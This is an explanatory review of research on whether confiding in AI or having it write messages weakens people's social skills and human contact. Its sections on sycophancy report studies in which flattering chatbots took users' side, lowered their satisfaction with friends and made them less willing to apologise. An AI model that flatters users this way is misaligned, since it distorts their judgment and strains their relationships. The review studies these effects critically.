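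Other studies also find little benefit from experience. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* lists a 2022 replication by Germer and colleagues that found largely no link between experience and results. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* (2026) examined online treatment for depression. The number of clients a therapist had already treated made almost no difference in one trial and was associated with slightly worse results in another. Experience therefore seems to make little difference, and the small decline is weak evidence that therapists get worse with it.

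However, patients' recovery is only a rough measure of a therapist's skill. At the university centre, differences between therapists explained only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved. Most of the rest depended on the patients and their lives, so a therapist could become noticeably better at listening without it showing up in these figures.

*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024) avoids this problem because its researchers scored 29 therapists' competence in standard role-plays. Therapists with more years of experience tended to score somewhat lower (r = −.33), though with so few therapists this could be chance. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −.6 to just above zero, so a large benefit from experience is unlikely.

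Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt they had developed over their careers. They also cite research in which therapists overestimated their effectiveness and failed to notice patients who were getting worse. Trained people who do this work every day seem to judge their own skill poorly, which is another reason to be cautious about chatbot users' reports of their skills.

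These findings don't show what happens when practice stops, because the therapists kept seeing patients throughout. Someone who drives every day may stop improving after five years and still be rusty after ten years without a car. Anna's sister may likewise have stopped improving long ago but still need some practice to stay as good as she is. The pilots who stopped flying for four months are closer to a test of what happens without practice, and they lost some abilities but kept others.

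### Practice with feedback

*Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, an article by three of the researchers for the Society of Clinical Psychology, tries to explain why experience doesn't help. It draws on research into expertise, which finds that chess masters, astronomers and accountants do improve over time. People become expert when their work is fairly predictable, when they can see clearly how it turned out, and when they can learn from their decisions. A chess player soon sees the result of a blunder, but a therapist who says the wrong thing may see only a patient who nods and comes back a little less hopeful the next week.

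Therapists at the university centre could look up their patients' scores at any time, but the centre left them to use the scores as they saw fit. The article contrasts this with a second agency, where supervisors routinely went through clients' scores with therapists. Every two weeks, staff could also meet an outside consultant to discuss clients who weren't getting better and to choose particular skills to practise. Therapists' results at this agency improved over time by a small but statistically significant amount, and the improvement did not seem to come from hiring better therapists or losing weaker ones.

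So patients' scores may help only if someone makes therapists review them and work out what to change. This evidence comes from one agency, and it wasn't compared with a similar agency that didn't hold the meetings. An organisation that works this hard on its results might also improve for other reasons, such as better morale.

Training does not guarantee improvement either. In *The Question of Expertise in Psychotherapy*, Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) write that studies have failed to show therapists improving with specialised training, and that the results of therapy have been flat for more than fifty years. Miller also worked on the university study and might be expected to take this view, but it fits the data from that study, whose therapists had to complete at least 24 hours of further education every two years to keep their licences.

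Some researchers now want therapists to train more like musicians and athletes do. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (2024), a pilot trial of an eight-week course, describes an approach in which therapists work on specific weaknesses over a long period with a coach who gives immediate feedback, and repeat the difficult parts outside their sessions with patients. For instance, a therapist might respond to the same angry client in a role-play six times, changing the wording each time, whereas simply seeing more patients rarely gives therapists a chance to repeat the same moment.

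Everyday life offers even less feedback than therapy does. Tom will answer "Thanks, means a lot" to a good condolence letter, and probably to a clumsy one too. Anna could write thirty such letters without finding out which sentence hurt, so she may lose little skill by leaving a few of them to AI, except perhaps some practice in imagining how Tom feels. But if she says something tactless while comforting her sister in person, she will probably see it in her sister's face and can try again straight away.

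This fits Vallor's argument about practice and feedback. It also suggests that the number of hours people spend together, or of messages they write, is a poor measure of how much useful practice they would lose by turning to AI. Anna may learn more from an evening with a friend who tells her she was unfair to her brother than from a month of pleasant conversation with colleagues. Such friends may also be the ones she is most tempted to replace with a chatbot.

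## Do findings about navigation, arithmetic and memory apply to social skills?

Findings about navigation and memory give some reason to worry about how AI will affect children's social skills, and about social tasks that people seldom do. They give much less reason to expect adults to get worse at dealing with people in general. People who predict that AI will weaken social skills often argue from these findings because there is little direct evidence on practice and social skills. They reason that drivers who follow GPS learn less about their route, and people forget what a computer saves for them, so someone who lets AI handle difficult conversations should get worse at having them.

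The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who delegate a task get less practice at it.
2. Skills weaken when people practise them less.
3. Social skills resemble the skills that researchers have tested, such as navigation and arithmetic.
4. Therefore, people who delegate social and emotional work to AI will get worse at it.

### How well the premises hold up

Delegation reduces practice if people would otherwise have done the task themselves. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* (Grinschgl and Neubauer, 2022) reviews studies in which people were more likely to delegate when a tool was quick and took few steps, when the task was hard, and often when they doubted their own ability. Anna is likely to be tempted to delegate a condolence letter, because the letter is hard to write and a chatbot is quick.

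There is good evidence that recently learned skills weaken when people stop using them completely. Most AI users instead use an old skill somewhat less often, and the evidence that this leads to a loss is much weaker. Heavy GPS users are at most slightly worse at finding their way, most children who used calculators could still do sums on paper, and experienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear decline after working with AI. Grinschgl and Neubauer add that experiments on offloading have followed people for only hours or days, so its effects over a lifetime are unknown.

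The premise that social skills resemble navigation, arithmetic and memory is the hardest to assess, because researchers have mostly studied the loss of non-social skills, such as flying, typing and first aid.

### Which skills fade, and how fast

In a typical study of skill decay, researchers train people, stop them practising and test them again later. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 such results. On average, scores fell by 0.95 standard deviations between the end of training and the later test. After more than a year without practice, the fall was about 1.3 standard deviations, though only three results covered a gap that long. A fall of that size would take someone from average at the end of training to below about 90% of newly trained people.

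The average loss was smaller after a gap of one to three months (0.65) than after one to seven days (1.0), probably because researchers used different tasks for short and long gaps. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and 88% came from laboratory studies.

A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025), estimates the speed of decline more clearly, using 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, or roughly one standard deviation in a year, and speed fell by 0.06 a month. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

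*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind that paper, found that people kept real-world skills better than artificial laboratory ones, and found signs that they kept complex skills better than simple ones. Even infrequent chances to perform a skill slowed the loss of accuracy. People also relearn quickly, so someone who gets back on a bicycle after ten years may wobble at first but soon rides smoothly. Quick relearning helps less when the first attempt matters. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying.

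Writing a condolence letter is a bit like giving first aid, in that most people seldom have to do it and can't practise in a real situation first.

### Where social skills fit

Neither meta-analysis covers social skills directly. Arthur and colleagues studied skills that organisations teach their staff, and excluded children and courses for parents. Tatel included only tasks with a physical component other than speech, which rules out comforting someone with words. We can still ask which of Arthur's categories a difficult conversation would belong to.

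| Type of task | Average fall in score (standard deviations) | A difficult conversation is mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive / physical | 1.15 / 0.75 | Cognitive |
| Judged by accuracy / by speed | 1.00 / 0.32 | Judged by accuracy |
| Open-ended / fixed sequence | 1.04 / 0.71 | Open-ended |
| Natural / artificial | 0.93 / 0.98 | Natural |

Three of the four rows put conversation among the skills that fade faster, but they probably overstate how quickly it fades. The rows overlap, since 85 of the 120 results for open-ended tasks came from cognitive tasks. Earlier studies had also found that people retain open-ended tasks better. The cognitive category is very broad too. According to Tatel, several of the studies that Arthur and colleagues included had people memorise nonsense syllables, which has little in common with calming an angry brother.

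The closest evidence on a social skill comes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the counsellor asks open questions and reflects back what clients say, so that they find their own reasons to change. *Sustaining motivational interviewing* (Schwalbe, Oh and Zweben, 2014) combined 21 studies of 987 working professionals, most of them in addiction treatment. Raters scored recordings of their conversations before and after a workshop, usually about two days long, and again months later.

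The workshops raised skill by 0.76 standard deviations. Six months later, professionals who received no further help had lost 0.30 standard deviations, or about two fifths of the gain. Those who received feedback or coaching after the workshop lost nothing on average, and three or four sessions over six months seemed to be enough to prevent a loss. The estimate for people without further help comes from only four groups, so it could be quite inaccurate, but it is close to what Tatel and Ackerman's estimates for other skills would predict.

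But these professionals kept counselling clients throughout the six months, so disuse alone can't explain the loss. They probably slipped back into their old ways of talking, which they had practised for years and took less effort. If so, the study is better evidence about whether new techniques last than about the everyday conversational ability they fell back on. The result also fits the finding that therapists need more than a steady supply of patients to improve.

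If Anna had taken a weekend course on supporting bereaved people, she would probably forget much of it within a year unless someone gave her feedback on her attempts, but she wouldn't necessarily forget how to be kind to her sister.

### The practice that remains

A driver with GPS can go months without working out a route, but it is much harder to go months without dealing with people. Fortune (2026) reports on 22 studies between 2005 and 2019 in which 2,197 people wore devices that recorded snippets of their day. Researchers estimated that they spoke an average of 12,792 words a day. *Post-pandemic social contact patterns in the United Kingdom*, a survey of 13,238 people in late 2024 and early 2025, found an average of about nine social contacts a day.

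Much of this contact isn't optional. Our World in Data's *Who do Americans spend time with over their lives?* shows that Americans in their thirties, forties and fifties spend much of their time with coworkers, and Anna can't have a chatbot deal with a colleague who is annoyed about the rota. Friends provide practice too. In *FRIENDS*, a study of adult friendships, 106 people answered prompts throughout their days, and more than half of their answers reported contact with a friend, usually in person. Distraction and humour were the most common ways of managing feelings during this contact, and people are unlikely to hand either to AI while a friend is sitting opposite them.

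Adults have also practised social skills such as reading faces since infancy, far longer than anyone practises a task in a laboratory. Continuing to practise a task after getting it right is called overlearning, and older reviews of skill decay described it as the most important protection against loss. Arthur and colleagues found only a small effect, but few of the studies they reviewed reported on overlearning, and its amount varied little in those that did. No experiment has tested how a few years of reduced practice affect such long-practised skills, though they seem likely to survive.

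There are also many different social skills. Someone who stops writing apologies may still be good at apologizing in person or noticing when an apology is needed. A tool that does one task well may therefore leave people practicing most of their other social skills, just as someone using a calculator still has to decide what to multiply.

Finally, other people react, and some will tell a person when they have been clumsy. UMKC's *Are We Talking Less Than We Used To?* points out that speech carries tone, timing and immediate social feedback. Writing often doesn't, so other people's reactions help most in conversation.

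### An illustration of the dose

The amount of practice a tool removes matters as well as the kind. The comparison below is only an illustration. It combines survey figures with assumptions about AI use, because nobody seems to have measured how much of their social interaction users delegate to AI.

If Anna drives through an unfamiliar town and follows her phone's GPS at all 20 junctions, she makes none of the decisions about which way to go.

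Estimates of how much time people spend in conversation vary widely depending on what is counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that people spent an average of 35 minutes a day socializing in 2025. It counts only the main thing someone was doing, so it leaves out most talk at work and over meals. An estimate based on the word counts is much higher. At 150 words a minute, a person needs about 85 minutes to say 12,792 words, and if other people say as much in reply, that makes nearly three hours of conversation a day.

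We assume that a typical user spends seven minutes a week asking AI about a message or a quarrel, and that a heavy user confides in it for half an hour every day. We also assume that all of this time would otherwise have been spent with people, which is the worst case, since some of it would have gone to television or sleep.

| Person | Handed over, narrow measure | Handed over, broad measure |
|---|---|---|
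| Driver following GPS through an unfamiliar town | 100% of turns | 100% of turns |
| Typical AI user (1 minute a day) | 3% of time spent socializing | 0.6% of conversation |
| Heavy AI user (30 minutes a day) | 86% of time spent socializing | 18% of conversation |

The typical user loses very little practice. Three quarters of the users in one American survey said they had never turned to AI for emotional support, so even an estimate of one minute a day may be too high. If following GPS for years is at most weakly related to people's general ability to navigate, handing over 1% or 3% of one's conversation to AI should hardly matter.

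For heavy users, though, losing even 18% of all conversation could matter if it went on for years, and people who confide in a chatbot every day may already have fewer conversations than average. The figures for heavy users depend most on the assumption that chatbot conversations replace human ones, so they show only how large the loss could be.

Minutes are also a crude measure, because some conversations give more practice than others. Anna might have three difficult exchanges in a year, such as the letter to Tom, an apology to her brother and a talk with a friend who owes her money. If she lets AI handle two of them, she delegates a tiny fraction of her conversation but loses two thirds of her practice at difficult exchanges. GPS also tends to take over the harder tasks, since people use it less in places they know, where they have little to work out. The analogy with navigation is strongest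 for these rare and difficult tasks. However, two or three attempts a year never gave Anna much practice, so she has less to lose than a surgeon who stops operating.

### Losses that people might not notice

Social skills may in some respects be more vulnerable than navigation, because their decline can be harder to notice. A driver who can no longer find the way learns this when the phone runs out of battery, but a person's letters might become stiffer each year without anyone mentioning it.

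Help can also make people overestimate their own ability. In experiments that Grinschgl and Neubauer describe, people who could use the internet to answer questions became overconfident about what they knew, and people who had searched online mistook what they found for their own knowledge. Something similar could happen with messages. If friends keep thanking Anna for letters that AI drafted, she may come to believe she has a talent for writing them.

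Other people would have trouble detecting a decline as well. The Polish clinics could see that their doctors were finding fewer growths because the clinics counted the growths found. Nobody counts tactless remarks, and researchers have no agreed test of social skill that covers everything from reading a face to ending a quarrel. Without a good test, reassuring results and claims that people are getting worse are both harder to trust.

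Avoidance may also lead to more avoidance. Someone who dreads difficult phone calls and has AI write a message instead feels relieved, and may dread the next call even more. This could start without any loss of skill, because doubting their ability is often enough to make people rely on an aid. Researchers suspect a similar cycle among nervous navigators. But getting lost usually makes people late at worst, while a rejection or an argument can discourage them from trying again for a long time.

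Young people's social skills are the least protected because they haven't had decades of practice. Research on skill decay offers little guidance about them, since they are still learning these skills. The calculator studies are more relevant, because the children who lost out were mainly those who hadn't yet mastered the skill. Young Americans were also getting less practice before chatbots became common. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) compares survey results twenty years apart and reports that people aged 15 to 24 went from socializing for an hour a day to 35 minutes. Most of the decline so far can't be due to AI, but a given amount of delegation now takes away a bigger share of the practice they have left.

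### The hollowed mind

Klein and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, argue that comparisons with older tools understate the danger. A calculator carries out a procedure and a search engine retrieves a fact, but a language model can also weigh evidence, connect ideas and reach a conclusion. In their view, people learn these skills only through slow work. AI offers a good answer without that work, and people tend to take it even when they know that this defeats their purpose. Klein and Klein call the result a hollowed mind, in which easy access to answers hides a lack of ability. They consider adolescents and young adults especially vulnerable because the parts of the brain that support judgment are still developing.

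This argument may fit social tasks better than arithmetic. Deciding whether Tom wants company is much more like weighing evidence than multiplying, because Anna has to combine his short reply with what she knows of his family, his pride and how he behaved after his divorce.

The evidence for the argument is weaker than its reasoning. Klein and Klein overstate what studies of GPS and search engines found when they treat these tools as well-documented cases of erosion. They also cite a study in which people's brains were up to 55% less active when they wrote with AI. Any tool that saves effort would be expected to reduce brain activity, whether or not it does lasting harm. Klein and Klein acknowledge the lack of long-term evidence and call for studies that follow students over time.

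They also limit their claim to situations where people are trying to learn. Someone who only wants a result, such as repaired software, may reasonably leave the work to AI. By that rule Anna could delegate her letter, since she is trying to comfort Tom and not to learn a skill. But people rarely learn to comfort others in a course. They learn by doing it when someone needs comfort, so with social skills it is hard to separate doing the task from learning how to do it.

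Klein and Klein's account is more reassuring about experienced adults. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI did better together when the person knew more than the AI, and they argue that prior knowledge helps people notice wrong answers. Most adults know a lot about the people close to them. Anna can see that a draft letter is too effusive for Tom, who hates fuss, and will probably change it. Her fourteen-year-old son, who has never written such a letter, might well send it as it is.

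## Does confiding in AI reduce contact with people or the ability to deal with them?

AI use probably reduces people's contact with others a little, but there is no good evidence that it makes them worse at dealing with each other. In the strongest experiment so far, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw others slightly more and felt slightly less lonely. But most of them had been using AI for practical tasks, and few for comfort. When researchers asked people to confide in chatbots for a few weeks, this mainly changed whom they wanted to talk to and had little clear effect on the time they spent with friends and family. None of these researchers tested whether people could still comfort a friend or settle a quarrel as well as before.

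### Two weeks without AI

Lonely people may use AI more in the first place, so comparing heavy users with light ones reveals little about AI's effects. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning how long people went without AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 306 had to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

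The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group. The coefficients (β) are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differed from each other before the experiment. The last column shows the percentile the effect would move someone to from the 50th percentile, the middle of the group.

| Outcome | β | The average person would move to |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | 46th percentile |
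| Loneliness, two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | 43rd percentile |
| Feeling of having people's support | 0.10 | 54th percentile |
| How often people met others in person | 0.18 | 57th percentile |

These effects are small and imprecise. The 95% interval for loneliness during the two weeks runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice as large as the estimate or close to zero.

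Participants also reported each day how many people they had dealt with. The 14-day group reported more, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. The average difference in time spent socializing was small enough to be due to chance, although it also grew over that period. Giving up AI had no clear effect on mood or general well-being.

Before the experiment, 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants had never used AI for anything social. So people who confided in AI can't account for most of the effect. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces contact by answering questions people would otherwise have asked each other. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT how long to cook lentils doesn't call her mother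 to ask, so they don't talk about other things either.

Some of the participants' later written answers support this. In about 8% of the answers from the 14-day group, people mentioned turning to others for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. In 19% of the answers, people described seeking out more company or spending longer in conversations. But 42% reported little or no change.

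The working hours of people who gave up AI did not change noticeably, and they socialized at least as much as before. If AI had been saving them time that they spent with friends, we would expect them to work longer and socialize less after giving it up.

### How far to trust the result

Participants reported their own loneliness and contacts, and they knew whether they had given up AI for one day or 14. Those who went without AI for the full 14 days earned an extra $80, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group. People paid to give up a technology may look harder for signs that life is better without it, or may feel they should have used the time to see friends. Zhao and colleagues had the other group give up AI for one day partly to reduce this problem, but going without AI for one day is very different from going without it for 14.

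The one-day group also had a higher dropout rate. About 74% of its members finished, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. The researchers adjusted for dropout and got similar estimates, although no adjustment can fully make up for missing people. About a fifth of those who finished the 14 days had used AI at some point anyway, which could make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

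When people stopped using AI, loneliness fell about as much for those who had used it a little each day as for those who had used it a lot. This is evidence against the idea that AI crowds out human contact minute by minute, because the heaviest users should then have gained most from stopping. Loneliness fell more for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers suggested it after seeing the result.

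The effect on loneliness was still there two weeks after people were free to use AI again. By then the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, so the experiment may have changed their habits. But ChatGPT records from the participants who shared them showed no clear difference between the groups.

At the same follow-up, people who had gone 14 days without AI also felt more competent. The questionnaire measured how capable they felt in general, and nobody tested what they could do, so this is not evidence that AI had been weakening their skills.

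### Asking people to confide in a chatbot

Several teams have studied the effects of confiding in chatbots by asking people to talk to them every day. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. By the end, the two groups showed no clear difference in loneliness or satisfaction with their social lives. They also gave similar answers about how their daily task had affected their relationships with family and friends.

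The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game group after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end. In a follow-up survey a month later, 62% of respondents from the word-game group had kept playing after the experiment, while 22% of those from the Replika group had kept using Replika. So people who are asked to use a companion chatbot find it easy to stop, though people who seek one out may not. Only 155 people finished the experiment, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those Zhao and colleagues found.

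For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues had 89 people spend at least ten minutes a day for five weeks on activities such as talking to AI about their struggles or trying to make friends with it. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would. "Interpersonal orientation", a measure of how much people like spending time with others, rose by 5.4% in the first group, but this doesn't necessarily mean that confiding in AI made them more sociable.

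It also rose by 2.2% in the other group. The gap between the groups was about 3 percentage points, with an interval from −0.9 to 7.2, so chance could explain all of it. The questionnaire also measures liking people, which is different from social skill. The study offers a little reassurance about contact, since both groups firmly disagreed that AI had become their main source of social interaction and cut into their time with friends and family.

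*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. By the end, participants felt slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Participants may have been busier, or home from a holiday.

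Participants who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, and they socialized less than the others even after accounting for how much they had socialized at the start. This comparison wasn't randomized, because Fang and colleagues assigned people a topic and a way of talking, by text or by voice, but let them choose how long to chat. The average was about five minutes a day, and one person averaged 28. Some people may have chatted more because they had less company, such as someone whose friends had just moved away.

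### Warmer chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters how hard a chatbot tries to be a friend. They adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, while the least was cold and formal. They then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

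People who talked to the warmer versions were no lonelier or less connected to others by the end than those who talked to the colder ones. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the warmer versions, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10, which makes substantial harm from warmth over four weeks very unlikely. However, this comparison is only between versions of a chatbot. The researchers also had a group who talked to AI only once, but they didn't assign people to it at random.

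People who had talked to the warmer versions felt about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a habit that people still want after they have largely stopped enjoying it. Such a habit might crowd out time with friends if it grew over several years, but four weeks was too short for that to show.

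De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, both in a single session and over a week. This result and Zhao and colleagues' finding that people felt less lonely without AI could both be right. For example, someone may feel better after telling a chatbot about their day, but call their sister less often that month because they have already talked about it.

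### A year with a companion

Two research teams have followed people for about a year, long enough for habits to form, but neither could control who used chatbots.

Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Their results depended on how they measured loneliness. People who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about feeling emotionally isolated. On a broader and more stable measure of how connected people felt, chatbot use did not clearly predict a decline in connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

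The broader measure deserves more weight because answers to a single question can change after a bad week. On that measure, loneliness seems to lead to chatbot use more than the reverse. That would also help explain why the heaviest users in the trial by Fang and colleagues were the loneliest. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who had chosen a companion for themselves. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (β = −0.17). The pattern was similar for people who used chatbots for companionship and for those who told them more about their private lives. People who spent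 less time with others also had lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues treat this as support for the idea that companions displace human contact. The support is weak because they asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether someone had stopped seeing friends because of a chatbot or had never seen much of them. Almost two thirds of the original participants were also missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them. People who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being. The second survey therefore probably missed many of the heaviest users, and perhaps some people who were doing well with their companions.

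They also point out that when someone turns from friends to an AI companion, the friends lose company and support too. The other studies leave this out, and no survey of chatbot users would detect it.

### Wanting to talk to people less

The clearest effects of confiding in AI are on whom people want to confide in. Fang and colleagues ran a 28-day trial in which they randomly assigned people topics to discuss with an AI. Shi and colleagues report that people assigned personal topics ended with a 10.3% lower preference for discussing personal issues with a human and an 11.6% higher preference for discussing them with an AI. Neither preference changed much among people assigned topics such as the history of technology. Because the assignment was random, the personal conversations probably caused the shift, though Shi and colleagues point out that a stated preference may not match what people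 do.

People may confide in AI partly because it flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users and affirm what they think. The study had 1,364 participants in four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship, with an AI in 12 conversations over three weeks. The AI took the user's side in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged the user in the third. The fourth group had no AI.

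People who used the flattering AI became nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to close friends or family. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral AI, but they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people had started to judge their friends against a listener who always understood them, much as Turkle predicts. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned to treat the measure as exploratory. The comparison is also only between two kinds of AI, because the group without AI didn't fill in the weekly questionnaires.

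People who spend as much time with others as before may still have fewer difficult conversations with them. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a problem with AI and then imagine raising it with someone close to them. After talking to the flattering AI, participants expected to have to work harder to make that person understand, and they were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Someone who feels this way might still have dinner with a friend but talk only about holidays, and so miss the difficult conversation, which is probably more useful practice.

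Again, the participants only said what they expected to happen. To learn whether it does, researchers would need to record real conversations, or at least ask people each evening what they had talked about.

### Teenagers

All these trials recruited adults, although the boldest predictions are about young people. The best-known figures on teenagers come from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), the full report of the Common Sense Media survey, which covered a representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17.

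FOX 13 News reported in *31% of teens find AI chats “as satisfying or more satisfying”* that 39% of the teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills in real life after practising them with a companion. Girls said this more often than boys (45% compared with 34%). The skill they mentioned most was starting conversations (18%), followed by giving advice (14%) and expressing emotions (13%).

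These answers count against the idea that teenagers use companions only to avoid people. A shy fourteen-year-old who practices greeting a new classmate is using a companion quite differently from one who stays in her room with a virtual boyfriend. But the answers aren't evidence that anyone's skills improved. Most people get better at starting conversations between 13 and 17, and a teenager who uses a companion during those years may credit it for the improvement. The survey didn't test skills, and it couldn't show how the same teenagers would have done without AI.

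Robb told Education Week (2025) that the share of teenagers reporting companion use was surprisingly high, and wondered whether some had counted ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, even though the survey defined companions clearly. If so, a teenager who asked ChatGPT how to invite someone to a dance might be counted among those who practised social skills with a companion.

Nobody seems to have tested teenagers' social skills before and after a period of using companion chatbots. Without such a study, we can't settle the disagreement between the teachers who tell Turkle that their pupils lack empathy and the teenagers who say that AI has taught them to talk to people.

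### From less contact to less skill

The same gap exists for adults. The Replika trial seems to have come closest to filling it. Guingrich and Graziano had participants rate their own social competence on the first and last days, but they don't report whether the ratings changed, and self-ratings would be weak evidence anyway.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested perspective-taking in an extra experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the flattering AI took the other person's perspective as much as those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no quicker to blame the other person. This is mildly reassuring about flattery, but one conversation is unlikely to wear away a skill people have practised all their lives, and the researchers say longer use might still affect it.

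The existing results would suggest a loss of skill only if AI took away a fair amount of useful practice over a long period. Zhao and colleagues provide decent evidence of a small loss of contact over two weeks, but some of the exchanges that AI replaced were requests for recipes and ideas. Such requests give little practice at comforting or apologising, though they do keep people in touch, which may be why loneliness fell when these requests resumed. There is also only modest evidence that adults' social skills fade when they get somewhat less practice.

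A serious loss of practice is more plausible for people who take all their worries to a chatbot. They may spend nearly as much time with friends but give up most of their serious conversations. The randomized experiments also include few such people, as they mostly recruit ordinary users and ask them to use a chatbot for ten minutes a day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review that appeared before the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, noted that even the strongest studies suggesting that companions replace socializing or weaken social skills had no comparison group without AI. It called for urgent, rigorous research on the question.

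Talking to AI could also increase contact with people. According to the review *Human 2.0?*, researchers randomly assigned college students to talk with an AI agent about either good social interactions or breathing exercises. Those who discussed social interactions reported more contact with people the next day. Two days later, they also replied faster in a conversation with a stranger. Faster replies might reflect greater interest more than greater skill, but the researchers observed this conversation instead of relying on self-reports. The effect seems to depend a good deal on whether the AI directs the user's attention towards other people or towards itself.

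Confiding in AI may affect people's ability to manage their own feelings more directly than their other social skills, because someone who opens a chatbot whenever they are upset rarely has to calm down alone. There is little research on this either. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, point out that researchers have paid more attention to whether a given chat makes people feel better than to whether repeated use strengthens or displaces their ability to cope. They interviewed 17 young Americans about how AI could help with difficult emotions. One described asking AI how to raise a painful subject with someone who tended to react badly, and how to end the conversation if it went wrong. For that person, confiding in AI was a way to prepare for a conversation that might not otherwise have happened.

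## What happens to people's own skills when AI writes their messages or advises them on relationships?

Months of AI help with messages can make people better at some of the work, at least when they get quick reactions to what they write. Customer-support workers who had used AI-suggested replies dealt with customers faster during AI outages than they had before they started using it. Some people who ask AI about their relationships say they have learned from it, while others describe acquaintances who can't answer a message without asking a chatbot first. Experiments have found a clearer harm from flattering advice, which makes people less willing to apologise, but the experiments didn't test whether people could still apologise well.

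### When the AI stopped working

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by text chat for a large American software company. About 80% of them worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of the workers a tool built on GPT-3, an early language model. During chats, the tool suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could copy, change or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

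With the tool, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least skilled gained most. To find out what the workers could do alone, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. These came without warning, so workers could not choose when to lose the tool or prepare for it. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the tool while running a test, and the share of chats without any suggestion jumped from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

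During these outages, workers' chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the tool. Workers who lost the AI three months after getting it were faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after one month were hardly faster. If the tool had been eroding their skills, workers should have become slower the longer they had used it.

The size of the improvement is hard to believe, though, because chats were only 10% to 15% shorter with the AI running, and workers are unlikely to be quicker without help than with it. The researchers warn that the estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and that customers who wrote in during an outage may have had different problems. Workers who never had the tool also improved with experience, from about 1.8 resolved problems an hour to about 2.5 over their first eight to ten months.

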